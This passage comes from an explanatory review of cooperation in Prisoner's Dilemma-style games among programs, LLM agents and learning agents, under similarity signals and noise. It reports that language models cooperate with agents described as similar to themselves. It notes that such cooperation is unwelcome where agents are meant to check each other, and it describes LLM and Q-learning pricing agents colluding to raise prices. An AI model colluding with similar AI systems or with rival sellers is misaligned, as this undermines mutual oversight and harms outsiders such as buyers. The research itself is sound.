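How similarity is measured affects who gains from cooperation. With a specially designed measure, programs can sustain any outcome that gives both players at least what they could secure alone. At G = 2, for example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that in games like this one, several natural conditions make the best equilibrium equally good for both players. One condition is that both programs receive equally accurate signals. If Bob's signal sometimes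 wrongly shows a difference between identical programs but Alice's never does, Bob's program sometimes defects by mistake and he earns more than Alice.

Finding these equilibria by trial and error is difficult. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex version of the game, in which the payoff was −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. When each network only learned the best response to the other, all 26 pairs ended at or near mutual defection. In another 28 pairs, each network first learned to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random networks, and then trained against the other in the same way as before. The networks lost some of their initial cooperation during this second stage, but 26 of the 28 pairs still cooperated partially, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

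### When a program has only a belief

A similarity signal compares two programs without identifying either. Duclaux and colleagues instead gave each program a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program on a known list. The program adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, and cooperates if the total reaches its caution level.

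The list contains the eight programs from the population simulations, including a one-round version of tit-for-tat that copies the move its opponent would make against a constant cooperator. With no information about the opponent, each program has a probability of 1/8. The tit-for-tat program would cooperate with five of the eight, a total probability of 0.625, so at a caution level of 0.5 it cooperates with everyone, including defectors. FairBot would cooperate with only three, a total of 0.375, so it defects against everyone. Because neither program's move depends on its actual opponent, the opponent has no reason to cooperate.

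Better information moves probability towards the true program and others that resemble it. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing how programs behave and, separately, how their code is structured. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. At a transparency of 0.48, for example, about as much uncertainty remains as in a choice among three equally likely programs.

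The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. The table shows the lowest level of transparency, tested in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. With a caution level of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 leads to mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. Populations below the thresholds nearly always ended in mutual defection, although in a few narrow ranges they cycled and cooperated about 20% of the time. The change is abrupt partly because the decision rule makes a program switch its move all at once when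 the total probability reaches its caution level. At a caution level of 1, any remaining doubt prevents cooperation, so the programs need full transparency.

Duclaux and colleagues assume one answer to the unsolved problem about proof lengths, and these thresholds depend partly on that assumption. Under the other answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at higher caution levels it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. They therefore claim a single threshold only under their assumption.

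The thresholds also reflect the caution rule more than missing information. In both methods, a program's distance from itself is zero, so the true opponent always receives the highest probability unless another program is indistinguishable by that measure. The eight programs all behave differently, so with beliefs based on behaviour, a program that assumed its opponent was the most likely candidate would be right every time, at any transparency above zero. The cautious programs defect because they add up probabilities across candidates instead of relying on the most likely one.

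Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about lookalike programs concerns information that really is missing. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always substitute a lookalike that makes whatever move it wants. If both players have undetectable deviations and their programs cooperate, Alice could substitute a lookalike that defects. Bob's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still cooperate, and Alice would gain. Mutual cooperation therefore can't be an equilibrium, and the same argument applies to any move that isn't a best reply in the ordinary game.

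Even a large amount of information about a program can be useless. Suppose Alice learns who built Bob's program, what language it uses and how long it is. If every combination of these facts fits both a program that would cooperate with her and one that would defect, she has learned nothing that can deter him. A single fact that could not be true of any defecting program would be more useful. For deviations to remain undetectable, each group of programs that look the same to Alice must contain at least one program for each possible move. With two moves and eight programs, a signal can therefore distinguish at most four groups.

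Duclaux and colleagues regard cooperation of this kind as unwelcome where agents are meant to check each other.

### Language models told how alike they are

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how language models respond to similarity signals. They told each of nine models that it was playing a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent that was between 0% and 100% similar to it, in steps of 10. Each model made ten decisions at every level. Without any mention of similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

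Six models moved from constant defection at 0% to constant cooperation at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. The change was sudden in DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma but more gradual in Gemini and Grok. The other three models behaved differently:

- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100%.
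- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven of ten decisions, then less at higher scores, and never at 100%.
- GPT-4o mixed its moves throughout and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.

In their written reasoning, many models treated the score as the probability that the other agent would make the same move as they did. Most assumed that an agent that didn't match them would defect, though a few assumed it would make the opposite move. These assumptions lead to different thresholds for cooperating. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a score of s, cooperating earns an average of 2s under either assumption. If an agent that doesn't match always defects, defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. If it makes the opposite move, defecting earns an average of s + 3(1 − s), so cooperating is better only when s is above 75%.

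This reasoning treats a model's own choice as evidence of what the other agent will do, an approach called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory considers only a choice's effects. It recommends defection at any score because neither agent's move affects the other's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason this way. Kundu and colleagues also found that the models usually justified cooperation as the best choice for themselves and rarely mentioned the benefit to both sides.

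Kundu and colleagues described such behaviour by defining an equilibrium in which a player who considers changing its strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability b. At b = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 identical players choose whatever shared strategy is best for them. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation is the only such equilibrium when b is above 1/2. Some games have no such equilibrium at intermediate values of b.

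The signal in this experiment gives weaker protection than the one Oesterheld and colleagues studied, where a player who submits a more selfish program increases the difference score that the other program receives. Both models here have their scores before they choose, so defecting changes neither score. A model that cooperates at 90% similarity therefore relies on the other agent actually reasoning as it does, because the score does not detect or deter an agent that reasons differently.

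The models' cooperation also depended only loosely on what the score meant. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt stated only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same relationship as a difference instead of a similarity. In another test, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from one of ten sources, which included moral dilemmas, personality questions, a difficult knowledge test and sequences of coin tosses or die rolls. The source made little difference. Gemini and Claude responded to scores based on pure chance, and only DeepSeek and Gemma treated such scores as uninformative. Even then, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67% when the meaningless score reached 100%.

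Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores for the same five models, using 150 questions from each of four tests. One method mostly counted how often two models gave the same answer. In the other, a model judged how similar its partner's answers and explanations were to its own way of thinking, without seeing its own answers. The models then played each other using these scores. The table shows their average payoffs, where mutual defection would earn 1 and mutual cooperation 2.

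| Source of the score | Formula | Model judges answers and explanations | Answers only | Explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory problems | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Difficult knowledge test | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

The last row shows the largest difference. The models often gave different answers to the knowledge test, so the formula produced low similarity scores and the models almost always defected. When they judged similarity themselves, they rated one another as much more alike and cooperated far more. Their ratings fell when they saw only the answers, which suggests that the explanations had made other models seem more similar. Models may well explain their answers in similar ways even when the answers differ.

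These misjudgements raised the average payoff, because both sides do better when they make the same generous mistake and cooperate. But they also leave a model open to exploitation by any partner that sounds familiar but acts differently. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the five models, had defected at every score in the first experiment, so a partner that cooperated with it because its explanations sounded familiar would probably get nothing.

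## What language-model and learning agents do in noisy games

A language model can play a repeated game by writing a strategy in advance or by choosing each move as it plays. A written strategy is easier to test under noise because researchers can turn it into code, run it for thousands of rounds and flip its moves at a known rate.

### Strategies written in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma. One prompt described the game and asked for a strategy, a second also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and a third disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation. For each model, prompt and attitude, they collected 25 strategies in plain English, which ChatGPT-4o converted into Python code. Matches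 lasted 1,000 rounds, and in the noisy ones each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

The attitudes then competed in a population of 12 agents. Each agent played every other agent, drawing one of its attitude's 25 strategies at random for each match. One agent, picked with probability proportional to its total score, produced a copy that replaced a random agent. This continued until all 12 had the same attitude. If scores made no difference, an attitude that started with four of the 12 agents would take over in a third of runs.

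Each table cell gives the result without noise, then with noise. The cooperators' lead, calculated from Willis and colleagues' payoffs, is how much more a cooperative agent earns than an aggressive one when there are four agents of each attitude. The last column shows how often populations that started with this mix ended up all aggressive.

| Model and prompt | Two cooperative strategies each earn | Aggressive earns against cooperative | Cooperators' lead | All-aggressive outcomes |
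|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, direct | 3.00 → 2.62 | 2.09 → 2.17 | 19% → 14% | 14% → 16% |
| ChatGPT-4o, self-critique | 2.99 → 2.61 | 2.57 → 2.47 | 13% → 5% | 19% → 28% |
| ChatGPT-4o, story | 2.82 → 2.74 | 2.29 → 2.53 | 21% → 6% | 13% → 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 2.99 → 2.07 | 1.42 → 1.45 | 65% → 24% | 4% → 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-critique | 2.86 → 2.05 | 2.18 → 2.02 | 23% → 1% | 16% → 37% |
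| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story | 2.64 → 2.51 | 2.24 → 2.42 | 17% → 2% | 14% → 17% |

Claude's cooperative strategies did badly in noise under the direct and self-critique prompts, earning less from each other than the 2.25 that two tit-for-tat players would average. Only ChatGPT-4o's story strategies matched the 2.74 that two generous tit-for-tat players with q = 1/3 would earn at this noise level. Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals, while ChatGPT-4o's did not. This may have contributed to Claude's low scores, since an accident that put one player behind could then trigger a defection.

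Willis and colleagues suggest that noise helps aggressive agents by masking their aggression, because there is less reason to retaliate against a defection that might be an accident. The payoffs support this for the story prompts, where aggressive strategies earned about 0.2 points a round more against cooperative ones with noise than without it. With the other prompts, the larger change was that cooperative strategies earned 0.4 to 0.9 points less from each other. Aggressive agents therefore did better by comparison, but not necessarily because they exploited others more successfully.

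Noise reduced the cooperators' lead in every row but never reversed it. It also removed one advantage of aggression. With ChatGPT-4o's direct prompt and no noise, an aggressive strategy did better against other aggressive strategies (1.81) than a cooperative one did (1.55). With noise, the cooperative strategy did better against them (1.69 to 1.52).

### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models, running the evolving population 500 times per condition instead of 100. The table shows how often populations that started with equal shares ended up all aggressive, first without noise and then with it.

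| Model | Direct | Self-critique | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 24% | 23% → 29% | 5% → 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% → 20% | 21% → 36% | 24% → 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% → 31% | 27% → 32% | 19% → 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% → 14% | 4% → 25% | 12% → 31% |

All-aggressive outcomes became more common in all twelve cases. All-cooperative outcomes usually became rarer, most sharply for GPT-5.4 Mini with self-critique, where they fell from 70% to 42%. But all-cooperative outcomes are a less reliable measure, because cooperative and neutral strategies behave almost alike. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the direct prompt and no noise, populations ended up all cooperative as often as all neutral.

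With noise, aggressive agents took over roughly in proportion to their starting share on average, as would be expected if noise simply erased the cooperators' advantage. When they started at 33% of the agents, all-aggressive outcomes rose from 13% without noise to 29% with it. When they started at 67% (eight of the 12 agents), these outcomes rose from 42% to 65%.

Two sets of strategies differed from the averages. Cooperation kept a clear advantage among GPT-5.4 Mini's direct strategies, with all-aggressive outcomes only 14% and 52% of the time from the two starting shares. Gemini 2.5 Flash's story strategies produced all-aggressive outcomes 40% and 77% of the time. The standard error is about two points, so aggression had a real advantage among the Gemini strategies.

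Zúñiga Bolívar also asked whether newer models handle noise better. With noise, all-cooperative outcomes fell by an average of about 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 7-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 8, largely because the earlier study ran each population only 100 times.

The comparison also depends on the measure. The newer Claude did worse on the average rise in all-aggressive outcomes, which was 17 points, compared with 12 for the older one. But it started from a lower level, and with noise the two ended up close together, at 27% and 23%. The coding also differed between the studies, with ChatGPT-4o coding every strategy in the original and each company's own model doing so in the extension. Running the population more often doesn't show how much the results would change if a model wrote another 25 strategies. A fair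 test would put old and new models through the same procedure, with several sets of strategies from each.

### Models that choose each move

Some experiments use a single planned defection instead of random errors. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated again. When told in the prompt that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in round 3.

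More information about the opponent didn't always lead to cooperation. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. That earned it the most points, since the other player was a program whose moves didn't depend on GPT-4's.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, added no noise, but their results can be used to calculate its effect. They asked each model 50 times what it would do after each outcome of the previous round, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The answers give a memory-one strategy for each model. The last two columns of the table show how two copies of that strategy would do in a long game with 1% errors. Pal and colleagues place GPT-5's strategy between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver, so the table uses the moves on which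 those two agree and the measured 54% where they differ.

| Model | Cooperates after CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Mutual cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | 93% | 2.96 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | 94% | 2.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | 84% | 2.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 2.74 |
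| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.04 |

Without errors, all five strategies would cooperate forever. When the models played each other without a known last round, every pair cooperated throughout, so none of these differences appeared in ordinary play.

Claude's strategy is Forgiver, which recovers well from mistakes when players take turns. When two copies of it move at the same time, a mistake starts the same echo as under tit-for-tat. Unlike tit-for-tat, Forgiver cooperates after mutual defection, so any further mistake ends the echo, but the copies still spend half their time in echoes. In Pal and colleagues' tournaments, which had no noise, Claude's strategies won 12 times out of 15.

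These calculations are sensitive to probabilities too small to measure with 50 answers. A model that never cooperated after being exploited in 50 trials might still do so 6% of the time. If Claude did, mutual cooperation would rise from 50% to 79%. The wording of the prompt matters even more. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost constantly.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) disturbed a game in progress. Two Gemini agents each chose how much to produce, and each earned its own output multiplied by (15 − total output). If both produce 5 units, each earns 25, and neither can gain by changing its output alone. If both cut back to 3.75, each earns 28.1. The agents each started at 5 and reached 3.75 by round 5.

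In round 6, the researchers set one agent's output to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75. The other agent retaliated by producing 5 instead of its own most profitable reply, about 4.7, giving up a little profit to punish the first. In round 7, the researchers cut the first agent's output to 2.5, well below the cooperative level, and the other agent returned to 3.75.

Yao and colleagues call this cut an apology, but it is more like compensation, because the agent that had gained now gave something up. The paper shows only one game of this kind, and does not show whether Gemini would have forgiven its opponent without the concession. A sample prompt for the paper's other game told agents to punish anyone who exploited them, so the retaliation may have been partly due to instructions.

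### Errors that nobody added

Language models can also behave erratically when the game itself has no noise. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared each model's moves in ten-round games with the simple rule they most resembled. The moves departed from that rule in 7% to 21% of rounds, depending on the model. These figures are only a rough guide to the error rate, because some departures may follow a more complicated rule. If all of them were errors, generous tit-for-tat could safely forgive only a small share of defections. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, its largest safe q would be about 0.27 at the lower rate and 0.03 at the higher one.

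Showing models more past rounds can make stray defections more damaging. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds, varying how many past rounds the models could see. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21% when it saw 80.

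Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that the record of both stays in the prompt for many rounds and encourages more defection. They tested whether the record's content mattered, or only its length, by replacing it with invented cooperative moves while keeping the prompt equally long. Cooperation largely returned. This supports their explanation but doesn't show that accidents started the decline, because the experiment did not separate stray defections from deliberate ones.

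Friendly rivals use a longer memory to return to cooperation, but many of these models seem to have continued whatever pattern they saw. Asking for a move without written reasoning often reduced the decline in cooperation, as did training on reasoning that looked ahead. After this training, Mistral-7B's cooperation rate when given an 80-round history rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game.

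Other studies without noise measure how models respond to opponents that defect on purpose. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes matches against 13 fixed strategies, among them tit-for-tat and permanent punishment. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) changed the opponent's strategy halfway through a game. Adapting quickly helps in that setting, but it would be harmful if the apparent change were only an accident. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the models adapted faster than its ten human participants.

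### What each mechanism needs to observe

Designers can change the rules of the game as well as the agents. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways of doing this:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and see each other's recent moves.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and see how each new partner behaved before.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, knowing in advance how it will act.
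- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on their moves.

Six models played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms themselves and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff after the more successful models had become more common. The researchers could not calculate this average for reputation.

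| Mechanism | What somebody must observe correctly | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The partner's recent moves | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | The partner's moves towards others | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | Also how those others had behaved | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | Who has delegated | 0.70 | 1.00 |
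| Contracts | Every move that affects a payment | 0.80 | 1.00 |

None of the main experiments included noise, so these scores measure how well each mechanism works when every move and record is correct. What each mechanism has to observe gives some idea of how errors would affect it.

Reputation looks the most vulnerable to noise. Tewolde and colleagues point out that it requires all the other players to judge a dispute between two players correctly. In their experiments, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. A player that defected by accident would therefore probably lose its next partner's cooperation. That partner would then have a defection on its own record, as under image scoring. Cooperation was lower when models were also shown the records of earlier partners, even though this information should help them recognise justified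 refusals. Shorter histories also worked better, which fits Liu and colleagues' findings.

A public message can at least give everyone the same information. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), the recipient in a donation game tells the whole community what the donor did. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least c/b, where c is the donor's cost and b is the recipient's benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, that threshold is 0.2. But one false report would mislead everyone. False reports can undermine cooperation even when nobody wants to exploit a cooperator, as in the Stag Hunt used in *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026). Cooperation in that game is worthwhile only if enough others cooperate, so an agent that sees fewer reports of cooperation may reasonably stop cooperating.

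Errors should spread less under mediation. If the mediator misses one player's decision to delegate, it may defect on behalf of the other, but nobody can retaliate in a one-round game. Contracts have the further advantage that a false entry only moves points from one cooperator to another, as in the earlier example of payments based on a public record. But both mechanisms need a third party that players trust to act for them or to enforce payment.

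The near-perfect scores after selection also depend on accurate play. Selection favoured cooperative models because they earned more. In Willis and colleagues' populations, noise removed much of that difference in earnings, so selection might favour cooperation less strongly if moves or records contained errors.

### Pricing algorithms and outsiders

Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between players can harm everybody else. This happens in Yao and colleagues' production game if the agents are sellers and the price is 15 minus total output. When the sellers cut output from 5 units each to 3.75, the price rises from 5 to 7.5. Each seller's profit rises by an eighth, while buyers get fewer goods and pay 50% more for each one. An error that breaks up this kind of cooperation helps the buyers.

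In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested whether unreliable information would prevent pricing programs from colluding. They adapted Green and Porter's cartel model, in which firms see a market price that also moves with demand. Their programs used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation and updates those estimates from experience.

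Given enough time to learn, the programs colluded, although nobody had told them to and they could not communicate. A low price set off a price war that was harsh at first and then gradually faded, whether the cause was a rival producing too much or weak demand. The programs had thus learned a form of punishment that tolerates false alarms, much like the one Green and Porter derived for human firms.

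Language models may not need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on them quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small differences in the prompt's wording affected how high the prices went.

Cooperation still depends on what the agents can observe. When Yao and colleagues' agents could see every other agent's output, they cooperated in groups as well as in pairs. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their profits. Calvano and colleagues' programs cooperated despite a similarly limited signal, but they had far longer to learn from it than agents playing games of about ten rounds. Hiding individual sellers' choices may therefore delay collusion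 between algorithms without preventing it.
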